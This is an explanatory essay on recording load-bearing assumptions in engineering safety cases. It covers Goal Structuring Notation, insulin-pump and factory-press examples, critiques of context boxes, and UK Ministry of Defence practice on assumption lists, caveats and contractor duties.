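# Explicit Registers of Load-Bearing Assumptions in Safety Cases

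## Safety cases and the assumptions they depend on

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms prepare safety cases, usually for a regulator, and since 2024 developers and governments have been adapting the practice to the most capable AI models. Most writers quote the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Def Stan 00-056. The ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats that definition, describing a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, uses the same definition for AI.

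The closing words of the definition are important. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) invites the reader to argue that an ordinary house-brick is safe. Nobody can do this without first deciding what the brick is for, since almost anything is dangerous if used the wrong way.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other industries followed, often after a disaster such as the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 or the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. A safety case requires an operator to explain why its system is safe, whereas under the older approach the operator showed that it had followed the regulator's rules. The explanation always depends on some unproven assumptions. Most are harmless, but a few are critical to the conclusion, and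 if one of those is false and nobody is monitoring it, the case fails unnoticed. One proposed remedy is to require an explicit register of assumptions, but people disagree about whether this would keep attention on the critical ones or only add paperwork.

### A small example: an insulin pump

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) works through a simplified safety case for an insulin infusion pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A claim is a statement that needs support from other claims or evidence. Hawkins first defines the terms in the main claim. "The pump" means the device described in the design document, as the factory ships it to wholesalers. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard to as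 low as reasonably practicable.

The argument then takes each hazard in turn. The project's hazard log, a running record of the ways the pump could do harm, has three entries: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. Each entry has a supporting claim that the makers have dealt adequately with the risk. Engineers break that claim down until they reach something they can support directly with evidence, such as test results or an engineering analysis.

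The step from the three supporting claims to the main claim is an inference. ISO/IEC 15026, an international standard on such arguments, treats an inference as the reasoning that derives a claim from other claims (its premises) in a specified context. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) points out that confidence in the conclusion then depends on both confidence in the premises and a justification for the inference itself.

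In the pump case, the premises might all be true and the conclusion still not follow, because controlling three hazards makes the pump safe only if there is no fourth. An engineer can add that condition as a further claim and support it. Graydon (2014) does this in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, where he redraws an earlier version of the pump argument and adds a claim that the hazard log contains all credible hazards. But the new claim also needs support, perhaps a description of how the engineers searched for hazards, and a reader can then question whether the people who searched were competent. The earlier version, which Graydon reproduces, even addresses the possibility that the commercial word processor used for the design document corrupted it, partly by citing the lack of any reports of such a defect.

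The writer of a safety argument has to stop supporting claims at some point. An assumption is a statement that the argument depends on but does not support. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a data format for exchanging such arguments between software tools, marks assumed claims differently from claims that still need support. This distinction is useful because it separates a decision to stop from unfinished work. Stricter logic would not remove the need for assumptions. Safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, and Graydon observes that even a machine-checked proof can mislead if the checking program is faulty or misused.

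### Four kinds of assumption

Assumptions differ in their subject, and so in who is placed to discover that one is false.

Some assumptions are about the system. The pump argument identifies the pump by its design document, so it depends on the assumptions that the pumps leaving the factory match the document and that nobody modifies them later. A factory inspection could test the first assumption. In Hawkins's example, the developers reply that their pre-release tests show the pump is tamper-proof, which turns the second assumption into a claim supported by evidence.

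Other assumptions are about use and environment. Hospital staff may not use the pump as the user's guide describes, and the manufacturer cannot find this out by examining the pump. The Ministry of Defence's template for a safety case report lists numbers of personnel, training levels, operating environment and time in service as further examples of what to state. Hawkins adds maintenance. A claimed failure rate for a component may come from an analysis that assumes servicing at a certain frequency, so whether the manufacturer's published figure is true depends on the hospital's maintenance budget.

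Assumptions about the evidence concern whether test results and analyses are as reliable as the argument requires. Suppose the engineers calculate the chance of an overdose with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures combine to produce a hazard. The failure data come from an earlier study of the components, and if that study is wrong, the result will be wrong even if the diagram is sound. Sometimes the evidence does not exist yet. The Ministry of Defence accepts that early in a project assumptions will stand in for things like trial results, and warns that the strength of the safety claim then depends on how realistic those assumptions are. AISI similarly says that writing a safety case for frontier AI now requires assumptions about the results of future experiments or the availability of new methods.

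The completeness of the analysis is the hardest of these to check, because reading a hazard log does not reveal what is missing from it. Hawkins gives the example of an infusion pump whose log has no entry for allergic reactions to the pump's materials, although such reactions were reported in earlier use of infusion pumps. The entry is easy to add, but a process that missed one hazard may have missed others. Hawkins therefore also asks for an argument about how the developers compiled the log, and a way for users to report new hazards once the pump is in service.

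These categories overlap. The servicing interval, for instance, is an assumption about use, but it also determines how far to trust a piece of evidence.

### How a premise gets buried

An assumption most easily goes unexamined when nobody states it. Kelly reports, from his own reviews of safety cases and conversations with other practitioners, that many contain hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but little explanation of how these bear on safety, so readers must guess at the argument. Compliance with a standard can also hide assumptions, because an auditor may check off every document the standard demands while the reason those documents add up to safety remains implicit. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of older standards whose drafters assumed that safety functions would be fairly simple and would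 not adapt much to the situation. Autonomous machines violate that assumption, and an auditor who only checks documents has no obvious way of noticing. Assumptions can also go unexamined when engineers reuse old work. *Safety Case Patterns* warns that they often copy the text of an old safety case into a new project, where the critical assumptions may no longer hold.

People also forget assumptions they have made. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), James Dewar's handbook for planners, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that, through familiarity, "have become buried in one's thinking". In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues find a roughly similar assumption in AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. The frameworks assume that a model below the capability thresholds does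 not pose unacceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues think that writing a safety case would force developers to state this assumption and defend it.

A safety case can also present a premise as if it were a definition or a limit of scope. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing safety arguments as linked boxes, has a context box for defining terms or limiting the scope of a claim. The GSN standard warns against misusing this box, and Graydon reproduces its example. In it, the claim is that a system fails less than once in a million years, and the context box states that the system has no common mode failures, in which a single cause disables several parts at once. That statement is a factual claim about the system rather than a definition. It is quite possibly false, and the failure rate depends on it.

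Graydon describes a hypothetical review in which two people divide a large argument between them. One finds a hazard list cited as context, takes the citation as explaining the term "hazard list", and sees nothing to check. The other, working further down the argument, takes the same citation as an assurance that the list is complete and assumes that the first reviewer has confirmed it. The list could go unchecked in this way without either reviewer being careless, though Graydon does not estimate how often this happens. Buhl and colleagues' outline for AI safety cases creates a similar risk. It lists assumptions under "scope", and its examples include assumptions about how well safeguards work. These are factual claims on which the system's safety may depend, but a reader who thinks the scope section only sets boundaries could easily overlook them.

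Premises are harder to find when they are in appendices or cited documents, far from the argument that uses them. Kelly quotes a passage from a real industrial safety case, with the system's identity removed. It carries forward the assumptions in section 3.4 of one cited document and, within a few lines, refers the reader to hazard 17 in section 5.7 of another. Each assumption is recorded somewhere, but to find out what they are, a reviewer has to get both documents, presumably in the right versions, and search through them.

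Vague wording causes a different problem, because the reader can see the assumption but cannot test it. The earlier pump argument discounts tampering partly because the patient group is "generally considered responsible". It is hard to say what observation would count against this, since it would still hold if a few patients opened the casing. Graydon suggests removing hedge words such as "usually" and "generally" from definitions in safety arguments, and the advice applies at least as well to assumptions. "No more than one patient in a thousand will open the casing" may be a guess, but observation could show it to be wrong.

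Finally, reviewers can overlook a critical premise in a long list of minor ones. The doubt about the word processor is legitimate, but a thorough engineer could write hundreds like it. If the completeness of the hazard log is item 140 in the same table and looks like every other item, the reviewer has little reason to stop there. Hawkins therefore tells developers to look for significant challenges to their argument and leave aside trivial ones of low impact. This advice is sound, but it presupposes that developers can tell which are which, and sometimes an assumption that everyone regards as trivial is critical.

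### Lists and registers

An assumption list is just a set of assumptions printed with an argument. An assumption register is a maintained record in which each entry has an owner, a status, and a link to the claims that depend on it.

In the pump example, a list entry might read only "the hospital services the pump every twelve months". A register would also name an owner in the hospital's engineering department, note that no service records have come in yet, and link the assumption to the claim about component failure. If the hospital later extends the interval to eighteen months, the list entry becomes false but stays in place. With a register, the owner has a reason to object, and the safety engineers know which part of their argument to reopen.

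A document's title does not reliably show whether a project has a list of assumptions or a register. The Ministry of Defence's procedure calls for an assumptions section in the safety case report, which could be just a list. It also suggests a standalone document, the Master Data and Assumptions List, which a project can issue, review and update well before the report appears, so that people with direct knowledge of the subject agree on the assumptions early. Despite its name, this document is close to a register, though the paragraph that recommends it does not call for an owner for each entry.

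A register that listed every assumption would make the important ones hard to find. Much of the discussion therefore concerns load-bearing assumptions, Dewar's term for those whose failure would change the conclusion or the decision based on it.

### Competing views

Kelly and other users of GSN would write assumptions into the argument diagram, next to the claims they affect. The Ministry of Defence's procedure points towards a managed register with its own cycle of review and agreement. Dewar would rank assumptions and focus on those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Hawkins prefers, where possible, to replace each assumption with a claim to support, an objection to answer or a condition to monitor in service. AISI wants to publish outline safety cases for AI with the guesses stated as open questions for outsiders to challenge. Some critics distrust lists altogether because people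 who set out to show that a system is safe will mostly find evidence that it is. In their view, a register becomes another part of what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a conclusion already reached.

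## Writing assumptions into the argument diagram

A reviewer who finds an assumption in an appendix still has to work out which claims depend on it. The best reason to use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is that it saves this work. The author draws the assumption beside the claim or reasoning step that needs it and joins the two with a line. Anyone who doubts the assumption can see which claim or step it directly affects, then follow the lines upward to find what else depends on it.

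Volunteers in the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association, maintain GSN. Their *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) says that drawing an argument does nothing to establish its truth, but claims that it helps readers understand the argument sooner and debate it better. In the standard's example, an argument assigns one safety integrity level (a grade of how dependable a safety function must be) to a plant's main protection system and a lower one to its backup. A reader of the diagram can question whether those levels suit the hazards, and the author may then have to add a justification. Without a diagram, the standard reports, reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" before they can discuss the argument.

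GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin distinguished the facts offered for a claim from the warrant, the often unspoken statement that justifies the step from those facts to the claim. An assumption attached to a reasoning step records part of a warrant. Kelly's York thesis, *Arguing Safety* (1998), set out the notation and a method for using it. Engineers from industry and universities agreed on a first standard in 2011, and this section describes version 3, from May 2021.

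### Six elements and two kinds of link

Core GSN has six elements.

| Element | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how supporting claims establish the claim above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition, a limit of scope or a reference to a document |
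| Assumption | Oval marked A | An "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy |

A SupportedBy line has a solid arrowhead and runs down from a claim to whatever supports it. An InContextOf line has a hollow arrowhead and usually runs sideways from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications.

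Because the definition of an assumption includes the word "intentionally", a claim that the author has not yet argued for does not count as one. The author leaves such a claim as a goal and puts a hollow diamond under it.

The effect of an assumption depends slightly on where the author attaches it. Suppose claims G2 and G3 support claim G1 through a strategy, and the strategy carries assumption A. The argument is then that G2, G3 and A together give good reason to accept G1. Without A, G1 might be false even if G2 and G3 are true. If the author attaches A to G1 itself, the argument supports only "G1, provided that A". If A fails in either case, G1 may still be true, but the diagram no longer gives adequate reason to believe it.

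Context fixes what a claim means or how far it extends, as when a box identifies the document that describes the pump. A justification does not change the meaning of any claim, though it may reassure the reader. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a strategy that relies on safety integrity levels, with a justification that the industry's standard permits this approach. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, while context and assumptions also apply to everything beneath that element.

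### The assumption that no hazard is missing

The standard introduces the assumption oval with the sentence "All credible hazards have been identified". The oval is attached to a strategy of arguing that the engineers have eliminated all hazards. It supplies the premise that no hazard is missing from the list, which Graydon added to the pump argument as a claim. A reviewer can ask who looked for hazards and whether they read the accident reports for similar machines.

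Kelly's six-step method, which the standard reproduces, indicates when an author should write such things down. The author

1. states a claim;
2. defines the basis on which it is stated;
3. chooses a strategy for supporting it;
4. defines the basis of the strategy;
5. works out the supporting claims, and returns to step 1 for each;
6. cites evidence, once a claim is simple enough for evidence to support it directly.

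The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group follows these steps for a fictional factory press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a named plant. At step 2 the author looks for terms that a reader might misunderstand, and adds context boxes for the design of the press, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" gets no box, because the rest of the argument is supposed to give that phrase its meaning. The guidance on step 2 covers the system, its surroundings and the terminology. It does not mention assumptions, although the notation allows them on a goal.

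At step 4, the author should record whatever the strategy assumes about the system, its users or its environment. One strategy for the press is to address all identified operating hazards, and here the author adds a context box that refers to the list of those hazards. Step 5 then produces three claims, one for each way the machine could trap an operator: hands under the plunger, hands in the drive machinery, and upper body in the drive machinery.

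The guidance tells the author to record any "significant assumptions" behind the strategy, but the press diagram has none. Yet the argument from three hazards to a safe press holds only if the list of hazards is complete, the same premise the standard used to explain assumptions. Electric shock is not on the list. A second strategy, compliance with machinery regulations, might cover it, and the omission may only be for brevity, since this is a partly developed teaching example. But an author could follow all six steps in good faith and still produce a tidy diagram that omits the most important premise, because the method depends on the author noticing that an assumption is significant, and buried premises usually go unnoticed.

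The same premise appears in other forms elsewhere in the standard. In a reusable template for software arguments, it is an assumption that "all system hazards have been correctly identified". In an example built upwards from a fault tree, it is a goal. The pump example has a context box that refers to a list of credible hazards, with a marker pointing to a separate argument about whether the list is adequate. All three are legitimate GSN, but a goal needs support, whereas an assumption only has to be stated, and a context box can be accepted without anyone stating that the list is complete.

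Authors can also put an assumption in the wrong place. Graydon reproduces an example from the first version of the standard in which the claim is that engineers have dealt with all *identified* hazards, and the assumption that all hazards have been identified is attached to the strategy below it. That strategy does not depend on the assumption, since a claim about identified hazards can be true even if others exist. The assumption belongs one step higher, in the inference from dealing with identified hazards to the safety of the whole control system. A reader who challenged the assumption where it is attached would conclude that the lower claim was in doubt, rather than the inference drawn from it.

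GSN has a similar problem with strategies. A strategy should only describe the reasoning, so deleting it should not change the argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that authors often put claims into strategies, where nobody supports or acknowledges them. It calls such strategies "load-bearing", meaning only that they carry part of the argument. Authors may also leave out a strategy they think is obvious, and must then attach any assumption about the reasoning to the claim above.

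### What a reader of a lower page cannot see

An assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, so under the standard authors don't need to repeat it there. Without this rule, large diagrams would fill up with copies of the same oval, and an author who revised the wording would have to find every copy.

But large arguments run over many pages. When an argument continues on a new page, the author marks the goal with a small shaded triangle and repeats it word for word at the top of that page. The standard does not require the author to copy the goal's assumptions too. Suppose the top claim about the insulin pump carries the assumption that the hospital services each pump every twelve months. Nine pages later, the author claims a failure rate for a component and supports it with a test report. The rate holds only for pumps serviced on schedule, but an engineer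 who knows the component well and is given only that page to check will find no mention of servicing.

To find every assumption in force at a given claim, a reader has to trace all the routes from that claim to the top. There may be several, because GSN allows one claim to support two or more others. Written as a rule, if A(g) is the set of assumptions attached directly to an element g, the set in force at g is

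In(g) = A(g) ∪ In(p₁) ∪ In(p₂) ∪ …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the elements that g directly supports. Software could apply this rule and print the full set beside each claim. The standard does not require tools to do so.

Inheritance is also too broad to show which claims really depend on an assumption. Attaching the servicing assumption to the top claim formally applies it to every claim in the argument, including those about allergic reactions to the pump's materials. When the hospital changes its servicing interval, the diagram shows where the assumption enters and which claims it could affect, but someone still has to work out which ones it does affect. Graydon thinks premises that apply to a whole area of a diagram complicate both review and later changes, and prefers to state a premise as a claim at the one step that uses it. This works well for the completeness of a hazard log. Other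 assumptions, such as how often the pump runs, may matter in twenty places, and it is then hard to avoid stating them once at the top.

### Reaching the assumptions behind the evidence

Core GSN lets authors attach assumptions to goals and strategies, but not to solutions, the circles that refer to evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) defines the data format for GSN tools and was written for version 2 of the standard. It includes the same restriction as a formal constraint that allows InContextOf links to start only from a goal or a strategy. Kelly's thesis was more permissive. One of its examples, which Graydon reproduces, attaches context directly to a fault tree to show that the tree depends on failure data from an earlier analysis.

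This restriction is awkward because evidence often depends on important assumptions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that a fault tree analysis may contain assumptions about the number of hours per mission or per year, and about whether parts of the system fail independently. If two valves share a power supply, multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the rate of joint failure. The working group mentions these assumptions in the text but leaves them out of the accompanying diagram. It suggests looking for them while building an argument upwards from existing evidence, then checking back down the structure. The downward check might reveal that the argument needs to show that the analyst was competent or that no common cause could disable several parts at once.

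An author can get round the restriction by attaching the assumption to the goal just above the evidence. In good GSN practice, that goal states exactly what the evidence shows, such as a hazardous failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. If the author attaches the assumption that components fail independently, readers will see it next to the number it affects. This is probably the best approach for one or two assumptions. Thirty assumptions from a fault tree would overwhelm the diagram, and some would need their own argument.

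Confidence arguments deal with that case. Hawkins and others proposed in 2011 that authors should separate the argument that a system is safe from the argument that the first argument deserves belief. Version 3 of the standard adopts the idea. A small solid square, called an Assurance Claim Point, marks a place in the main diagram and carries an identifier that leads to a confidence argument somewhere else, which may be another diagram or just a paragraph of text. The author can put the square on

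- a link from a claim to its supporting claims, to argue that the inference is sound;
- a link from a claim to its evidence, to argue that the evidence establishes the claim;
- a link to context, to argue that the context is appropriate;
- a context or solution element that refers to a document, to argue that the document is trustworthy.

A square between the failure rate and the fault tree could lead to a confidence argument that the components fail independently, with a wiring inspection as evidence. The author would then be arguing for independence instead of assuming it. Anything the author still cannot support can appear as an assumption in the confidence argument.

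The pump example in the standard shows how such an argument works. One square marks the document describing the pump's design, because the safety argument might use the wrong version. Another marks the link between that document and the main claim, because a patient might alter a pump so that it no longer matches its description. For each doubt, the author looks for counter-evidence and then considers sensitivity, meaning how much the main argument would suffer if the doubt were justified. The response to the doubt about tampering is that the pump checks its own readings and would very probably detect the change. Assessing sensitivity is close to asking whether an assumption is load-bearing, so the confidence argument at least gives authors a place to answer that question.

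The main diagram shows only a square and a label such as "ACP2", so a reader can see that a doubt exists but not what it is. It is also unclear whether an author may put a square on an assumption. Among elements, the standard allows squares only on those that refer to documents or similar artefacts, and it gives context and solutions as examples. The slides announcing the new version, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), also list assumptions and justifications. I think the standard is right by its own definitions, because a statement with an argument behind it is hardly "unsubstantiated", and the author should redraw it as a goal.

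### Passing assumptions between modules

A safety argument for an aircraft may contain one company's argument about the engine and another's about the brakes. GSN lets each company write its part as a separate module. An assumption in the engine module can matter to the people responsible for the whole aircraft, who may never see inside that module.

Version 3 handles this with "public" and "away" elements. The engine module's author marks an assumption as public by adding a small symbol to the oval, which makes it part of the module's interface, the set of elements other modules can see. Another author can then cite it as an away assumption, which is drawn as a half-oval on top of a rectangle. The away assumption repeats the original wording exactly and names its source module.

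The rule for interfaces partly makes up for the problem of lower pages. When a module offers a claim for others to use, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group requires the interface to include all the context and assumptions that apply to it, even those that the author attached much higher up. A company may hide the rest of its argument to protect trade secrets, but it may not hide this context or these assumptions.

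Someone then has to check that the modules fit together and record the result in a contract between them, either as a table or as a further argument. In the standard's example, a claim must hold seven days a week, but the claim supporting it comes from a module whose context covers only Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid, however good the weekday evidence. Other mismatches are harder to spot, such as tests run on a processor with a different speed from the finished product's. The working group admits that knowing which contextual information to record is extremely difficult for complex systems. An interface also includes only what the module's author wrote down, so an implicit assumption remains implicit on both sides.

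### Context boxes that hide a claim

Graydon counts the context box among GSN's key innovations, but argues that its definitions allow conflicting readings. In his example, the claim "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" has a context box reading "Control System Definition". A reader could take the box in at least three ways:

- The author is asserting that the system in operation matches the definition. This could be false, so somebody has to check it.
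- The author is only identifying the system under discussion, which is neither true nor false.
- The author is pointing to a document where the reader can look up details. The effect on the argument is then unclear, because the reader could look up anything.

Graydon finds support for the second and third readings in Kelly's thesis and in version 1 of the standard. Confidence arguments, however, treat citing context as making claims about it. On this account, anyone who cites a hazard list claims that it lists this system's hazards and that it is good enough for every step that relies on it. Graydon argues that the two accounts cannot both be right, and that the disagreement lets each of his two reviewers leave the hazard list to the other.

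His remedy is to restrict context to definitions. Each box would have the form "X: Y", where X is a term in the argument and Y is its meaning, and a reader would judge the argument as if Y replaced X. Anything that could be false would have to go elsewhere. He concedes that authors would have to write a little more, and he had few published arguments to test the remedy on.

The standard partly addresses this problem. Its language rules require a context box that refers to a document to use a noun phrase, such as "Hazard list", and reserve full sentences for explanations such as definitions. Assumptions must be full sentences. A reader can therefore tell from the grammar that a box labelled "Hazard list" does not assert that the list is complete. The guidance on erroneous use of context adds that a fault tree offered in support of a failure rate belongs in a solution, and that the statement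 about common mode failures belongs in an assumption.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also describes a staged review that should catch mistakes. Reviewers first identify the parts of the argument and check that the author has used the notation correctly. They then look for structural faults such as circular reasoning, ask whether the argument is clear enough to judge, and criticise its substance. This criticism includes checking coverage, which means whether the evidence deals with everything in the conclusion. An audit of the evidence follows.

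This reply holds for factual sentences in context boxes, but not for references to documents. "System has no common mode failures" breaks a rule that a reviewer can apply without knowing anything about the system. "Hazard list" is a noun phrase in the correct box, so it passes the early checks whether or not the list is complete. The audit does not cover the list, because it concerns evidence and GSN does not treat a document cited as context as evidence. A good reviewer might question the list when checking coverage, but the working group says that spotting what an argument omits takes extensive knowledge of the field. The procedure also does not settle which of two reviewers should check context that both rely on, which was Graydon's original problem. Experiments on readers are a better guide than the rules to how often reviewers notice such problems.

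Version 3 contains both of the accounts that Graydon found incompatible. It still forbids using context for information meant to support a claim, but it now lets authors attach confidence arguments about whether context is appropriate and trustworthy, which only makes sense if context is itself a claim. The working group acknowledges that it has not clearly explained how the new extensions interact with each other and with older guidance, and leaves this to a later version. An author who attaches a confidence argument to every important document answers Graydon's objection, because the hidden claim about the hazard list is then explicit. But these arguments are optional, and authors who have not noticed that their argument depends on the context are the most likely to omit them.

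### Assumptions as data

The same ambiguity affects how software stores arguments. OMG's exchange format, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), gives each claim a status, and SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* sets out how GSN elements translate into SACM. An assumption becomes a claim with the status "assumed", and a justification becomes a claim with the status "axiomatic", meaning that people accept it without argument. A context box becomes a reference if it refers to a document and an axiomatic claim if it explains something.

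So on the SACM reading, a sentence that Graydon would call a definition, neither true nor false, becomes a claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's metamodel gives the example "The contractors for this project are BTR construction". In the standard, a similar box explains who "the contractors" are in a claim that they followed certain safety principles. If a second firm did some of the work, Graydon would keep the definition and conclude that the claim doesn't cover that firm. Under SACM, the context would be false, and somebody should have checked it.

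A program could easily use the status labels to collect every "assumed" claim in an argument and print an assumption list. Version 3 makes identifiers compulsory, so each entry would have a stable name. The list would omit any premise that the author had drawn as context. It might also miss assumptions that cross between modules, because the translation rules that SCSC publishes cover away goals, solutions and context but not away assumptions. The GSN oval does not record who is responsible for an assumption or when anyone last checked it. The nearest thing to a status is a cross, from the notation's extension for recording objections, which marks an element that a critic has defeated.

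## Keeping a separate register: defence and nuclear practice

People who favour a separate register think project staff need to know who agreed to each assumption and when to check it again, so that they notice when it stops being true. Military equipment can stay in service for decades, and the people responsible for it usually move on much sooner. The UK Ministry of Defence cites its high staff turnover and the difficulty large organisations have in remembering past decisions as reasons for keeping structured written records of safety decisions. If an engineer assumes in the second year of a project that crews will train on a simulator, staff in the fifteenth year need to know, before the simulator closes, that the safety case depends on that training.

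### Agreeing assumptions early

The ministry's safety case procedure, SMP12, calls for early agreement on assumptions that evidence cannot replace. An assumption about a trial result is needed only until the trial, but one about how soldiers will use a vehicle ten years from now may be needed for most of the vehicle's life.

The timing matters because each report supports a milestone. The ministry lists ten points at which a major project would typically produce a report, including clearance to begin trials, commitment to production and introduction to service. An army driving instructor who first sees an assumption about crew training in a finished report can object only by delaying the milestone or sending the engineers back to their analysis. Earlier in the project, the engineers could have changed the assumption with little rework. The ministry warns that if a project allows too little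 time for review, reviewers may miss problems or refuse to sign.

The ministry suggests using a Master Data and Assumptions List (MDAL) to get this agreement. Defence projects also use such lists as the agreed basis for cost estimates, so accountants and safety engineers can use the same entry for annual mileage. SMP12 is ambiguous about whether a project must have an MDAL. It mentions the list only as an example of a mechanism in its paragraph on assumptions, but later includes it among the things that the safety case's body of information "will include". The ministry doesn't specify in either passage what an entry should contain.

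Suppose the engineers designing an armoured vehicle assume that each one will travel no more than 5,000 kilometres a year, and use this to calculate how often the brakes will fail. When the project submits its outline business case, an early bid for approval, the ministry expects it to identify such assumptions and justify its strategy for dealing with them. The project enters the figure in its MDAL and sends the list to the regiments that will drive the vehicle. If the regiments expect 8,000 kilometres, the engineers recalculate the failure rate or shorten the interval between brake inspections. The agreed figure then goes into the safety case report. The entry should stay open until the army disposes of the vehicle, because it concerns future use and no trial can close it.

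An agreed entry does not necessarily have an owner. The ministry's rules for signing safety case reports distinguish between agreeing a document and authorising it. Those who agree a document accept that it fairly represents the situation, as far as they know, while the person who authorises it also accepts responsibility. If agreement means the same thing for the MDAL, the regiments confirm the mileage to the best of their knowledge when they sign, but nobody commits to reporting a later increase. The ministry does name a custodian for the whole safety case. This is the project member with formally delegated responsibility for safety, who keeps the role even when a contractor maintains the documents. In a large project, the custodian could be answerable for hundreds of assumptions and would learn that one had failed only if somebody told them.

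### Hazard logs and caveats

Defence projects already track the status of entries in one register, the hazard log. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current Part 1 of Def Stan 00-056, the log ordinarily includes the status of each hazard and any outstanding corrective actions.

A hazard log and an assumptions list record different things. The armoured vehicle's hazard log would include brake failure, its causes and the inspections that reduce the risk. Its MDAL would include the assumed distance of 5,000 kilometres a year. If the regiments drove twice that distance, nothing in the hazard log would change, even if the project had completed every action in it.

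The UK Ministry of Defence also expects projects to follow up any risk they have not yet reduced far enough. Before anyone authorises a safety case report, the project should enter the risk in the hazard log as an uncompleted action, add the action to its safety plan, and agree who is responsible for it. SMP12's paragraphs on assumptions contain no matching rule for an assumption still unconfirmed at the milestone.

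A caveat can partly fill this gap. Sometimes a project has to pass a milestone with incomplete information about a safety issue, and may then attach a caveat to the safety case, such as a temporary limit on use. If nobody has tested the vehicle's brakes on ice, for example, a caveat could keep it off icy roads. The ministry wants the person with delegated authority to consider four questions:

- How will the people who need to know about the caveat find out?
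- How will anyone enforce it?
- Does it create new hazards or make existing ones worse?
- If there are several caveats, could they interact in a way that reduces safety?

The first two would be just as useful for ordinary assumptions. An MDAL entry about annual mileage has little effect unless the regiments know about it and somebody reads the odometers.

Removing a caveat also takes a deliberate decision. The ministry says projects should plan the removal carefully, with reviews and the normal approvals process. Even after a successful trial on ice, somebody would have to review the results and approve the change before the restriction was lifted. This is close to what supporters of registers want for every important assumption. But a caveat covers only a gap that the project has noticed. The ministry evidently expects pressure on that judgement too, since it warns projects against rushing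 it to meet a milestone.

### What contractors must record

SMP12 is guidance for the Ministry of Defence's own projects. Def Stan 00-056 applies to the companies that build the equipment, because the ministry writes it into their contracts. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For Issue 8, published in October 2023, the ministry changed all the "should" requirements in Issue 7, from 2017, to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity.

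Under Issue 8, contractors shall record

- all assumptions behind their assessment of failure modes (the ways in which parts can fail) and behind their estimates and evaluations of risk;
- their assumptions about any known equipment that theirs will connect to or interact with;
- the assumptions that other organisations are entitled to make about their own equipment.

Records of risk work must be good enough for someone else to review and reconstruct the work. The other two requirements work as a pair. Suppose one company supplies a navigation unit that works only below a certain electromagnetic field strength, and another supplies a radio for the same vehicle. The first company records the field strength it assumes, and the second records the maximum field strength that others may rely on its radio not to exceed. If the figures conflict, the contractors must reconcile them, possibly by changing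 whichever product is still in development. This resembles the contract between GSN modules, but it is a duty on companies and applies whether or not anyone has drawn a diagram.

The ministry acknowledges that the scheme "will not be infallible", since contractors can anticipate only some of the ways people will use their equipment. A contractor who never imagined a use would have no reason to record an assumption that rules it out. The ministry says it is trying to limit the risk without imposing an excessive burden.

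The standard also requires contractors to include assumptions about safe use in three documents, so that the assumptions reach people who can act on them. The safety case report goes to those accountable for buying the equipment, an information summary to those who integrate and operate it, and a command summary to those accountable for it in service. An officer who never reads the safety argument might therefore still learn about the 5,000-kilometre assumption.

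Once the equipment is in use, a contractor who supports it must compare the safety case with service data and look for where operations differ from what was predicted or assumed. If the odometers show 9,000 kilometres a year, the contractor must decide whether this requires remedial action, and tell the relevant stakeholders if it does. This is the strongest requirement in these defence documents for checking whether an assumption is still true, but it depends on the contract. A company hired only to design the vehicle might have no such duty and no access to the odometer readings.

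The standard does not, however, require an assumption register. Contractors must "implement a hazard log", keep it up to date and make the status of every hazard's controls visible throughout the contract. They need to record assumptions only as part of the "information set", which the ministry describes as a label for data that contractors would normally produce anyway. It expects the information set to be spread over documents, databases and spreadsheets. A company could therefore comply by recording each assumption in the file where it first arose, and a reviewer might then have to search dozens of files to find them all.

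The ministry and a contractor can also agree to tailor the standard by removing or replacing requirements that do not suit the contract. The contractor has to show that the change does not harm safety or the evidence for it. The Ministry of Defence published guidance on compliance the same day as Part 2 of the standard. In it, the ministry uses "shall" and "should" interchangeably and tells readers not to infer necessity from either word, so a "shall" in Part 2 is not evidence that a contractor has to do anything.

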